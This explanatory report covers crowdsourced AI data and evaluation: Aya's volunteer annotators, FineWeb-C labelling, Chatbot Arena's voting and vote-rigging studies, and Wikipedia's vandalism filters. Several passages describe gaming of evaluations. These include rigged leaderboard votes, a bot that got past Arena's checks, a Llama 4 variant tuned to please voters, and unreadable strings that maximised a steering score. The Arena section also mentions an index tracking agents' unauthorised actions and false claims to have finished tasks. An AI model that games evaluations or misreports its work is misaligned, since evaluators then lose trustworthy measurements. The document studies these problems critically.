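The 65 released languages had a median of 15 annotators and a mean of 24.75. That gives a total of about 1,609, which counts some people more than once because they worked in more than one language, so at most 54% of those who registered contributed to these languages. English had the most annotators, 130, and was a second language for 95 of them.

In each of 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every pair. One person supplied everything in Zulu, and another did so in Sindhi. Both languages have more than ten million speakers, so the problem was recruitment.

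The totals were also uneven across languages, from 14,597 pairs in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Singh and colleagues found no direct correlation between a language's number of annotators and its number of pairs, though Malagasy also had one of the most even distributions of work. Asian languages received 58.8% of all contributions and African languages 27.4%. European languages received a small share, although they made up 42 of the 101 languages the organisers originally wanted to cover. Singh and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to volunteer if they think technology serves their language badly. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out.

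If one person writes everything, that person also settles questions with no correct answer. Yoruba, Japanese and French speakers must choose how formally to address someone, and the project left this to each annotator. Singh and colleagues warn that French data might cover the food and history of France while leaving out Québec, Togo and Senegal. Such choices would vary among thirty writers, and a model could learn from the variety, but a model trained on one writer's work learns that person's choices as the norm for the language.

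### Peer review without a peer

Peer review needs a second person who knows the language and has time to read. Sindhi had only one active annotator, so nobody edited or rated what that person wrote. Zulu may have had someone else who gave ratings, but nobody else wrote or edited anything.

Review also becomes difficult well before a language is down to one writer. If the most active person writes a fraction *s* of the entries, the others must review *s*/(1 − *s*) of that person's entries for each one they write. At 50% this is one review per entry, which is manageable. It rises to four at 80% and nine at 90%, and few volunteers will do that much checking.

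The lack of reviewers also makes the absence of complaints hard to interpret. The website had no button for reporting offensive text, but Singh and colleagues considered the risk of such text low because of peer review. They received no reports of it in eight months, though they acknowledge that nobody may have audited some entries. In a language with only one contributor, there would have been no reports whether the entries were good or bad.

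A small paid audit could have filled part of this gap. The project paid professionals 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct machine translations for a separate set of test prompts, and a second professional checked each correction. This work covered Arabic, Hindi, Spanish, French, Serbian and Russian, for which reviewers are relatively easy to find. At the same wage, reading 100 random entries for three minutes each would cost 150 dollars, or 1,800 dollars for the 12 most concentrated languages. If the reader found no errors in the 100, the true error rate would very probably be below 3%.

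*Myanmar XNLI* (2025) offers some evidence that a second reading helps. It describes a Burmese dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Local translators and annotators produced the first version, then more skilled people reviewed it, and the review improved the accuracy of trained models by up to 2 percentage points. But that task has right answers, while a chatbot's style is partly a matter of taste. A second reader of an Aya entry could correct its grammar or facts, but some of their other changes might reflect only a different preference for how a chatbot should talk.

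Some checks don't require a speaker of the language. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of text collected from the web, 51 volunteers inspected samples in about 70 languages, using dictionaries and internet searches where they couldn't find a speaker. A person with a dictionary can usually tell whether a Zulu prompt contains a question or request, though not whether it sounds natural.

### The contributor who misread the task

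That check would have caught the best-documented mistake in Aya. One contributor made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without understanding what a prompt was. The contributor used part of a passage as the prompt and the rest as the answer, without asking a question or giving an instruction.

A language model learns to continue text before anyone trains it on instructions. Instruction data should teach it to do what a user asks, but these entries contain no request. The text itself may have been good, and Singh and colleagues note that a short instruction to complete the extract would have fixed the format.

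Nothing about this person suggests vandalism, and repeated questions wouldn't have exposed a mistake that was the same every time. The project's points would have encouraged the contributor to continue. Each pair written from scratch earned two points, so 3,684 pairs would earn 7,368. The organisers also sent certificates and clothing to people who passed 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions.

The organisers had tried to prevent such misunderstandings by regularly giving examples and holding weekly introductory meetings, where newcomers submitted their first entries together. But nobody had to pass a check before writing thousands more. If the website had stopped each newcomer at 20 entries until someone had read them, this case would have produced only 20 bad entries. A prolific contributor's honest mistakes are especially hard to notice in a small community, as they were on the Scots Wikipedia,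 where an editor with poor Scots wrote thousands of articles.

The mistake may also have reached the test data. Singh and colleagues set aside 250 random entries in each of seven languages, including English and Standard Arabic, for testing models. Even without misformatted entries, when a few people write most of the examples, a random split puts their work in both the training and test data, so a model can score well by imitating their habits.

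### What the Aya Score rewarded

At first, the leaderboard counted contributions. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score to give weight to quality as well:

$$\text{Score} = \max(0,\,Q-3)\times E + \frac{T_+}{T}\times C$$

Here *E* is the number of pairs a volunteer edited and *Q* is the average rating of those edits on the five-point scale. *C* is the number of pairs the volunteer wrote from scratch, *T* is how many of them other people judged, and *T*₊ is how many they approved.

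Suppose someone edits 200 pairs, and the edits receive an average rating of 4. The same person writes 300 new pairs, of which reviewers judge 50 and approve 40. The edits earn 1 × 200 = 200 points and the new pairs earn 0.8 × 300 = 240, for a total of 440. Edits with an average rating of 3 or less earn nothing, which should discourage pointless changes.

Volume still affects the score heavily. A volunteer who writes 1,000 pairs with 60% approval gets 600 points, while one who writes 500 with 95% approval gets 475. The approval rate can also rest on very few judgements. If reviewers have seen only one of someone's 1,000 pairs and liked it, the other 999 earn full credit. For a volunteer whose work nobody has judged, *T* is zero and the formula is undefined, so it cannot score the people whose work most needs checking.

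After the organisers introduced the score, volunteers submitted more pairs and wrote longer answers. The extra length isn't surprising, since the guidelines encouraged volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Reviewers' criteria also included full sentences, so reviewers would tend to approve longer entries even if the extra length didn't help users. But length and approval had a correlation of only 0.27, so length accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval.

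The comparison also lacked a control group, because all languages got the score. During the project, the organisers ran sprints and added Google sign-in, which brought volunteers from new countries. Any of these could have changed who wrote and how much. A better test would mix pairs from before and after the change, hide their dates, and ask new reviewers to compare pairs of similar length.

The score probably led contributors to write longer answers, and perhaps to try harder, but the evidence that it improved quality in other ways is weak. A full sentence is usually better than a one-word answer for training a chatbot. Beyond that, length is largely a matter of taste, and it was one of the main causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

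### Five active days

Aya's annotators were active for an average of five days. They tended to contribute a lot soon after joining and then less and less, although a small group kept going for long periods. Many people contributed only one or two entries, and few stayed long enough to learn the format and then check newcomers' work.

Aya's rewards may have helped to keep the small group of contributors, but they also encouraged that group to supply more of the data, because the last gift came at 5,000 contributions. *CommonLID* (2026), a volunteer project to label the language of web pages, offered authorship of the paper to anyone who labelled 100 documents, or all the documents in a language that had fewer than 100. Further labelling did not count towards authorship, so this seems a better way to attract several people per language than a leaderboard with no upper limit.

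### Where the pairs went next

The project trained its own chatbot on 199,500 of the pairs in 64 languages, according to *Aya Model* (2024), and other projects quickly adopted the data. The widely used open training mix described in *Tulu 3* (2024) includes Aya. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that Aya is the only source in the mix's multilingual category, and *DynamixSFT* (2025) reports that it contributes 100,000 examples, about a tenth of the total. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which describes language models for Egyptian Arabic, lists the same 100,000 examples in a mixture built from Tulu data.

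Each reuse makes an uncorrected error harder to remove. Tulu's makers generally kept existing human-written answers, reasonably assuming they were worth keeping. If they drew their 100,000 Aya examples at random, and Aya had released all 3,684 misformatted entries, about 1,800 of these would be in Tulu's mixture. A user of a later mixture would have no obvious reason to look for them.

*BYOL* (2026) found only 688 Aya pairs in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. It added machine translations of Aya pairs from English, Italian, German, French and Spanish, bringing the Chichewa set to 10,884 examples, over 90% of them translations. This reduces the influence of the few Chichewa writers, but the added examples reflect what speakers of those five languages chose to write about. Aya had recruited native speakers partly to avoid importing other cultures through translation.

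### FineWeb-C: publishing who labelled what

A later volunteer project made the same shortage much easier to see. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, explains in *FineWeb2-C* (2024) that volunteers would rate how educational web pages are so that developers could train filters for text in many languages. The volunteers also flagged pages that were garbled or in the wrong language. The educational ratings depend partly on the reader's opinion, though they are not preferences between answers.

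The first release of Hugging Face's *fineweb-c* dataset included only the 12 languages with at least 1,000 labels. The company later lowered the threshold to 10, and the dataset card lists 90 entries, counting different scripts of a language separately. In 26 of them, one person did all the labelling. Seven of these have 1,000 labels each, so they would have met even the original threshold.

Counting labellers would be a better threshold, but it can mislead too:

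| Language | Accounts | Share of labels from the most active account |
|---|---|---|
| West Flemish | 1 | 100% |
| Japanese | 5 | 99% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3 | 98% |
| Swedish | 8 | 47% |
| Vietnamese | 11 | 32% |
| Basque | 16 | 30% |

Japanese appears to have five labellers, but one supplied 990 of the 1,000 labels, and another account has almost the same username.

The project's most active volunteer submitted 4,614 labels, of which 4,573 were in five regional or historical varieties of German, including Bavarian and Middle High German. This person supplied at least 95% of the labels in each variety. The size classes in Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025) and the individual totals on the dataset card imply that 32 of the project's 465 contributors supplied more than half of its labels.

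Hugging Face said it might have more people label the same pages in languages with many active volunteers. Vietnamese already had 2,869 labels for 1,000 pages, while the dataset averaged at most about 1.3 labels per page. This is a practical use of volunteers, but it adds redundancy where review is already possible and leaves the one-person languages unchecked. Interest also faded quickly. Volunteers had submitted 59% of the final labels after about two weeks, and the main effort was over by July 2025.

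FineWeb-C handled disclosure better than OpenAssistant did with its rankings. It published each individual label with a code for the person who gave it. For most languages, it also listed how many labels each person had submitted. A developer can therefore leave out languages with one labeller or limit one person's weight. The dataset also reports how far labellers agreed that a page was problematic, but users should ignore this figure where only one person labelled the page.

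*InstructLR* (2025) took another approach to working with a small group, for Zarma, a language spoken mainly in Niger. A language model wrote 50,000 drafts, and an automatic checker with grammar rules and glossaries flagged 4,563 as most in need of attention. Five native speakers volunteered to assess the drafts, and their chance-corrected agreement on 351 samples was 0.793. Focusing on 9% of the material allows more than one person to read the same item, which was impossible with Aya's single Sindhi contributor. But the checker relied on a language model with only a basic understanding of Zarma, so fluent mistakes and foreign assumptions could easily have remained in the drafts it didn't flag.

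## Chatbot Arena: anonymous visitors vote on answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Unlike Aya, which had no second person to read a volunteer's work in some languages, Chatbot Arena has millions of visitors. But its operators know little about them, and normally only one person judges each pair of answers.

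### Free models in exchange for votes

Visitors can use leading models for free, including some unreleased ones. In "battle mode", a visitor types a prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names makes it harder to vote out of loyalty to a company. Visitors can also pick two models by name, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Unlike OpenAssistant's rankers, who were given a rulebook, Arena's visitors apply whatever standards they like.

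The site was renamed LMArena and later Arena, and now belongs to Arena Intelligence. As LMArena, it raised $150 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports another round in October 2026, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, which valued the company at $3.1 billion. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, who have contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

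Arena does not pay its voters, but it sells an evaluation service built on their votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts annualised revenue from this service at $100 million. The service's customers include AI labs, so Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into scores, as reward models do, but it scores whole chatbots instead of single answers. It also stretches the scale, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

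$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its battles, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. Adjacent models on the leaderboard are often only about 10 points apart, so small errors can change their order.

Only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers, so Arena doesn't have the multiple votes per comparison needed to calculate how often voters agree. Instead, it relies on comparing each model with many opponents on many prompts. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error of its score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of its number of votes. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 7 points after 10,000.

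Arena shows this uncertainty by giving each model a rank spread as well as a rank. For the best rank in the spread, Arena counts as ahead only the models whose margins lie entirely above the model's own. For the worst rank, it also counts the models whose margins overlap. Suppose a model scores 1,300 and three others score 1,330, 1,315 and 1,290, all with margins of 10 points. The model ranks third, but its spread runs from second to fourth.

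Collecting more votes does not remove a bias that many voters share. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its scoring formula, so that the fitted scores no longer include the bias's average effect. For instance, if the left-hand answer won 55% of battles between equal models, that advantage would not raise a model's score.

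This correction is a good way to deal with a known bias, but it does not recover the information a careful vote would have provided. A preference for the left-hand side suggests that some people hadn't read both answers. Arena applies a similar correction for style, which is harder to justify as removing an error. People may sincerely want a longer answer or one with headings, whereas they have no good reason to prefer the left side of a screen.

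### How the votes become training data

Arena publishes some of its conversations and votes, and shares others privately with the companies whose models took part. These records are suitable for training reward models. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* mentions a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict human preferences, which is essentially what a reward model does.

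Developers can also use the votes to test a reward model. They give it a prompt and two answers, and count it as correct if it gives the higher score to the answer the visitor chose. Random votes limit the accuracy any model can reach. If 10% of the votes were coin flips, a reward model that predicted every sincere vote would be correct only 95% of the time. If partisans cast that 10% instead, a reward model that had learned their bias could predict more votes correctly than one that hadn't.

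Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) point out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that the makers of several automatic tests, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, cite a high correlation with Arena's rankings as evidence that their tests work. These tests have another AI model judge the answers, so an error in Arena's votes could affect evaluations that collect no votes.

Arena describes its shared data as prompts, voting outcomes and model pairings. Without an ID for each voter, outsiders cannot tell how many votes came from the most active visitors. OpenAssistant's rankings had the same problem.

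### What 10% bad votes did in 2024

The site had collected about two million votes by October 2024. In a December 2024 study, Zhao and colleagues treated a public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models as ground truth, then replaced some of the votes to see how three models' ranks would change.

With 10% of the votes made random, Llama-2-13b rose five places, Mistral-7b fell five, and Llama-2-7b stayed where it was. With 5% made random, Llama-2-13b fell two places. These erratic shifts look like chance. Random votes shrink the gaps between models without favouring any of them, and the three models together appeared in under 10% of the comparisons, so each had fewer than 2,000 votes on average. With more votes, carelessness should affect the order less.

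Partisan votes did more consistent damage. When 10% of the votes were partisan votes for a chosen model, Llama-2-7b rose four places, Mistral-7b seven and Llama-2-13b at least nine. Collecting more votes doesn't reduce the damage if the partisan share stays the same. A model that would win half its battles under honest voting wins 55% if a tenth of its votes are guaranteed wins, which adds 35 points to its score whether it has 1,000 votes or a million. Getting a tenth of the votes is far easier for a new model, because Arena can list it after as few as 1,000 votes.

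By 2024, Arena used bot detection, limited the daily votes from each internet address, removed repeated prompts, and compared each voter's ratings with past patterns. Zhao and colleagues considered these defences better at catching bots than at separating careful people from careless ones. The bot checks were also unreliable. In October 2024, the researchers' program got 100 queries and votes past them. It voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the ranking.

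One possible remedy is to drop people who often disagree with others. To test whether disagreement signals carelessness, the researchers recruited four motivated computer science students, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged answers from four pairs of models to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They rated five aspects of the answers, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the 20 combinations of aspect and model pair and averaged about 0.06, barely better than chance.

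Only four students took part, and they rated separate aspects instead of casting one overall vote. Still, if careful people agree this little, a filter based on agreement would discard many of their votes along with the careless ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. They also argue for keeping honest votes on close calls. If visitors split evenly between two models, the ranking should show the models as equal.

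### Hundreds of hostile votes

A month after Zhao and colleagues' study, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) published *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, which estimates how many votes an attacker would need to raise a model's rank. They worked on a copy of about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models to avoid contaminating the real ranking. Hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In a larger test, 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.2% of the historical total, raised the target models by around ten places on average. A simpler attack with the same number of votes raised them by about four.

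Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attack's gain by only about one place. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate simulation, in which about a thousand votes could change the rankings if the site had no bot protection or other defences. The researchers worked with the site's developers on countermeasures.

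Min and colleagues also tried three defences:

| Defence | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend voters who keep casting the same vote | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Helps only against repetitive voting |
| Flag voters whose pattern differs from normal users' | Caught some attacks, but detection fell to 20% for an adapted attack that kept over 85% of its gain | May flag sincere people with unusual tastes |
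| Discard votes that contradict past results | Strictest setting cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven | Discards honest upsets |

The third defence has a modest benefit but a serious side effect. Suppose honest voters prefer one model to another in 75% of battles. At the strictest setting, the filter discards any vote against a model whose expected win rate is above 70%, so it would remove every honest vote for the weaker model. The stronger one would then appear to win every time. The filter would preserve the old ranking by deleting votes that could correct it, and a reward model trained on the remaining votes would learn far too large a gap between the two models.

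These results are from simulations, and Arena now has almost 50 times as many votes. That should make it harder to change the rankings of established models, but each newly listed model still starts with few votes. Min and colleagues told the site about the threat in September 2024, before publishing.

### Arena's checks in late 2026

Arena has since tightened its filters and started to publish dated notes on them. In July 2025 it strengthened its handling of repeated prompts. It now keeps only a limited number of conversations for each of the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Arena also uses an AI classifier to find conversations in which the visitor tried to learn a model's name, and drops them. These account for less than 4% of votes.

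In September 2025, Arena added a filter for people with statistically unusual voting patterns, to remove arbitrary votes. Judging a person's whole record is more sensible than judging each vote, for the reason Zhao and colleagues gave. Arena doesn't say how many votes the filter removes or how many honest voters it wrongly flags as careless. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and rankings barely changed. Either the newly removed votes were doing little harm, or the filters were missing the harmful ones.

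Arena could measure this by hiring people to vote normally, carelessly or for an assigned model on a private copy of the site, then counting how many in each group the filter flagged. Test items would cost less. Most battles have no right answer, but a battle between a good answer and an obviously broken one does, so it would expose visitors who weren't reading.

### Twenty-seven private versions

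A criticism made in 2025 changed more of Arena's rules than the vote-rigging studies did. It concerned what AI companies could do without any dishonest votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, the company behind Aya. Cohere also enters its models on Arena, and the authors became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

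"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that companies could test several private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. For January to March 2025, it lists 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none found from academic labs. Meta's total rises to 43 when the separate ranking for models that handle images is included.

Choosing the best of many scores produces a gain even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score probably benefited from luck. The expected gain is 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.5 with ten and about 2 with 27. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

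Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can gain from noise if it can hide the lower score. Arena's better argument was that new votes on the released model soon remove any boost from luck. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would give an initial boost of about 11 points. The standard-error formula gives a similar figure of about 14.

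*The Leaderboard Illusion* claims a much larger effect. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures come from simulations in which the versions really differ in quality, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily. For 20 versions to produce a gain of 50 points, their quality must vary with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it varies that much.

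The two sides also disagree about whether such a gain is a problem. A version that really appeals more to voters will keep its advantage however many new votes are collected. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are finding the version that best suits Arena's visitors, which may not be the most useful one elsewhere.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to update its policies. Even if every vote was sincere, the score didn't measure how good the ordinary version was.

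### Who receives the volunteers' data

When a company runs its model on its own online service, it sees the visitor's prompt in each battle the model takes part in, so companies with more models and more battles per model collect more free data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34% of battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for the small company Reka.

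Arena answered that it showed the best models more often to make the site more useful, and that large labs happened to have many of them. This policy is reasonable for a free chatbot service but less suitable for a research project meant to measure all models equally well. It also gives the largest companies more material to train on.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data to see whether the data helps. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about human votes because Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The researchers note that Arena-Hard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for one trained specifically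 on this kind of prompt. Entering the trained versions on Arena itself would have been a more direct test.

### What the dispute changed

The revised paper settles some of the factual disagreements. Arena had accused the researchers of understating the share of open models by leaving out those with downloadable weights, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The revision reports those models separately from other open models, and the two groups total 38.6%. It also includes the margins of error that Arena said were missing for the identical copies.

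The two sides still disagree about whether Arena favoured large companies. Arena says any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. Singh and colleagues say only some companies knew they could test many versions at once. In its reply, Arena promised a future policy that would explicitly let every company do this, which suggests the earlier wording hadn't been clear.

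The researchers made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late 2026, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Companies get private results and can withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
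| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models in the battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

The last change addresses a serious complaint from Singh and colleagues, who had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena has also weighted its calculations since July 2025 so that frequently shown models don't count for more. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The newer text allows adjustments for "overall user experience" without mentioning new or leading models.

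Arena also labels some scores as preliminary. It first proposed to do this only when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers any model that companies tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. This approach works well against lucky scores but does nothing about versions that companies have tuned to Arena's voters. The simplest remedy for such tuning is to publish all the private scores, which Arena has not agreed to do.

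### High scores for gibberish

Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The ranking uses signs such as whether people downloaded the files or complained. These measures need checking too. One was meant to measure how well models respond to correction, but models earned credit only for fixing mistakes that a user had pointed out. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit, so Arena rewrote the rule in September. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

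In a much smaller project, a crowd competed on an automatic score for good behaviour. Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3*, published in September 2026, describes a game by Soham Padia, a master's student at Northeastern University. Padia wrote 135 pairs of answers that differed in qualities such as empathy, fairness and respect for privacy. Padia compared the internal activity of the open model Olmo 3 on each pair and found a pattern associated with the better answers. Players submitted short texts to place before a prompt, and the game scored how strongly each text pushed the model towards that pattern.

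A few dozen people made roughly 600 submissions, and the top 36 were all unreadable strings of word fragments and symbols. Padia had expected thoughtful writing about values to do well, but the best entry in plain English, which asked for kindness, respect and compassion, came 37th with a score about 2.7 times lower than the winner's. One player had used a program to search for high-scoring strings, sometimes changing a single fragment between submissions.

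Finding high-scoring text was the point of the game, so these players were not vandals. The score didn't measure what Padia had wanted it to, and extra votes would not have fixed this because there was no noise to average out. Ai2 quotes Padia's conclusion that "a metric becomes an optimization target the moment you expose it". Human voters would have rejected the gibberish at a glance, but they are easier to win over with confident, friendly or well-formatted answers. A developer who trains on their votes therefore still needs another way to check that the answers are true.

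## Wikipedia: stopping vandals without losing newcomers

Wikipedia's editors can settle most disputes by checking a source, but Chatbot Arena usually can't check its votes that way. Wikipedia also keeps every version of every article, so anyone can undo a bad edit by restoring the previous version, which editors call reverting. Most edits therefore appear immediately, and volunteers check them afterwards. English Wikipedia received about 142,000 edits a day around 2019, and its volunteers had built several layers of software to help check them. The software removes a lot of vandalism, but it probably also helped drive away well-meaning newcomers.

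### The path of a bad edit

Suppose someone replaces a paragraph about a politician with an insult. Before the page is saved, an edit filter compares the change with patterns that volunteers have written. The possible responses range from warning the person to refusing the edit, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes. Anyone whose edit the filter refuses can report a false alarm, and editors are supposed to discuss a filter thoroughly before letting it refuse edits.

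If the insult gets through, a program called ClueBot NG may revert it. An administrator known as Tawker wrote the first such bot in 2006, when vandals were adding the name of Squidward, a cartoon character, to articles across the site. Tawker's bot recognised that pattern and undid the edits, whereas ClueBot NG learns from examples of good and bad edits. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that by 2012 ClueBot NG was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds.

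Volunteers known as patrollers look for what the bot misses. Some read the public list of recent changes, where coloured flags mark suspicious edits. Others use Huggle, a program that shows one suspicious edit after another and lets them approve or revert each with a click. The flags come from machine-learning models. For many years, a service called ORES provided these models, which estimated the probability that an edit was damaging.

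An edit may also appear on someone's watchlist, a list of recent changes to the pages that person follows. People who follow an article often know its subject, so they may notice a false but plausible date that no program would flag. If the vandal persists, an administrator can block the account or internet address.

If the bot caught 40% of vandalism and patrollers caught 75% of the rest, only 15% would remain. The true figure is probably higher, because different programs are likely to miss the same harmless-looking vandalism. Watchlists are valuable because they add a different kind of check.

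### False alarms and missed vandalism

ClueBot NG reverts edits without human approval, so its operators let it miss a lot of vandalism to avoid reverting good edits. According to the bot's own Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, they cap the false-positive rate at 0.1%, or one good edit in a thousand. At that setting, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism. With an older cap of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

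If 10,000 edits include 300 acts of vandalism, the older setting removes 165 of them along with about 24 good edits. The stricter setting removes 120 along with about 10 good edits. By choosing the stricter setting, the operators let through about three more acts of vandalism for each good edit they spare. This seems a sensible trade-off, because patrollers can still remove the vandalism later, while a newcomer whose first edit is removed may never return.

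reframetech, a German project on algorithms, describes one such false alarm. A new user called Ariana added that the actor Ellie Kemper was voicing a role in the children's series *Sofia the First*. This was true, but the addition was short, full of names and not formatted in Wikipedia's usual way, and ClueBot NG deleted it. The bot judged the edit by features common in vandalism and had no means of checking the fact.

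Patrollers can tolerate far more false alarms because they check each edit before reverting it. Their main constraint is time. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, calculate that volunteers reviewing ten edits a minute would need 483 hours to read one day's 290,000 edits to all language editions. They estimate that a reasonably good model can remove 90% of edits from the queue while leaving almost all of the most blatant vandalism in it for review. That would reduce the work to about 48 hours, which would take 24 people instead of 240 if each patrolled for two hours.

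Catching less obvious damage takes longer. Halfaker and Geiger give one threshold for the English model, and Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives a looser one:

| Flag edits scoring above | Damaging edits caught | Edits left to read | Daily reading time for 290,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (read everything) | 100% at best | 100% | 483 hours |
| 0.148 | 91% | 26% | 124 hours |
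| 0.299 | 75% | 12% | 58 hours |

The two thresholds may belong to different versions of the model, and the reading times assume that models for other languages perform as well as the English one. The figures still show that returns diminish quickly. If 340 of 10,000 edits are damaging, roughly the rate these figures imply, patrollers using the stricter threshold read 1,200 edits and find 255 damaging ones, or one in five. With the looser threshold, they read another 1,370 edits and find only 53 more damaging ones, or one in 26.

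About four in five edits flagged at the stricter threshold are not damaging. A bot that reverted them all would do serious harm, but the same scores help people decide which edits to review first. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model is good enough to revert edits automatically or only to prioritize them for review, because damaging edits are rare. In the sample used to test the English model, 743 of 19,445 edits were damaging, so a program that approved every edit would have been right 96% of the time.

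ORES had a second model that estimated whether an edit was made in good faith. Halfaker and Geiger added it because patrollers wanted to treat vandals and clumsy beginners differently. The training labels came partly from editors who judged edits without seeing who had made them. But the finished model still used information about the author. In one example, it gave an edit a 6.1% chance of being damaging if the author was registered and 8.8% if not.

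### How flags change patrollers' decisions

Patrollers see the flag before they judge the edit, so it could influence their decision. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) measured this influence in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. It compared edits that scored just above a threshold, and so were flagged, with edits that scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical in quality, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is the effect of the flag.

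The jumps were large. On English Wikipedia, a "maybe damaging" flag raised the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17%, and a "likely damaging" flag raised it from about 25% to 47%. The effect also depended on whether the author had an account:

| Flag | Author | Revert rate just below the threshold | Revert rate just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
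| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without flags, patrollers reverted unregistered people's edits two to three times as often as registered people's edits with similar scores. Flags nearly closed this gap, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can reduce unfair suspicion of unregistered editors. But the gap narrowed because patrollers reverted registered editors more often when their edits were flagged, and they also reverted unregistered editors more often with a flag than without one.

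The results for newcomers with accounts are less encouraging. Most committed editors soon create a user page, a kind of profile, so a missing page suggests that an editor is new. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a user page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no clear difference between these two groups at the higher thresholds.

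The researchers checked whether the extra reverts were mistaken by counting how often a third editor undid a revert. For unregistered authors, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% of reverts to 2.81%. For registered editors without a user page, they detected no change. They take the drop as evidence of fewer unfair reverts, but it is weak evidence, because a mistaken revert is undone only if someone notices a stranger's lost edit and cares enough to restore it.

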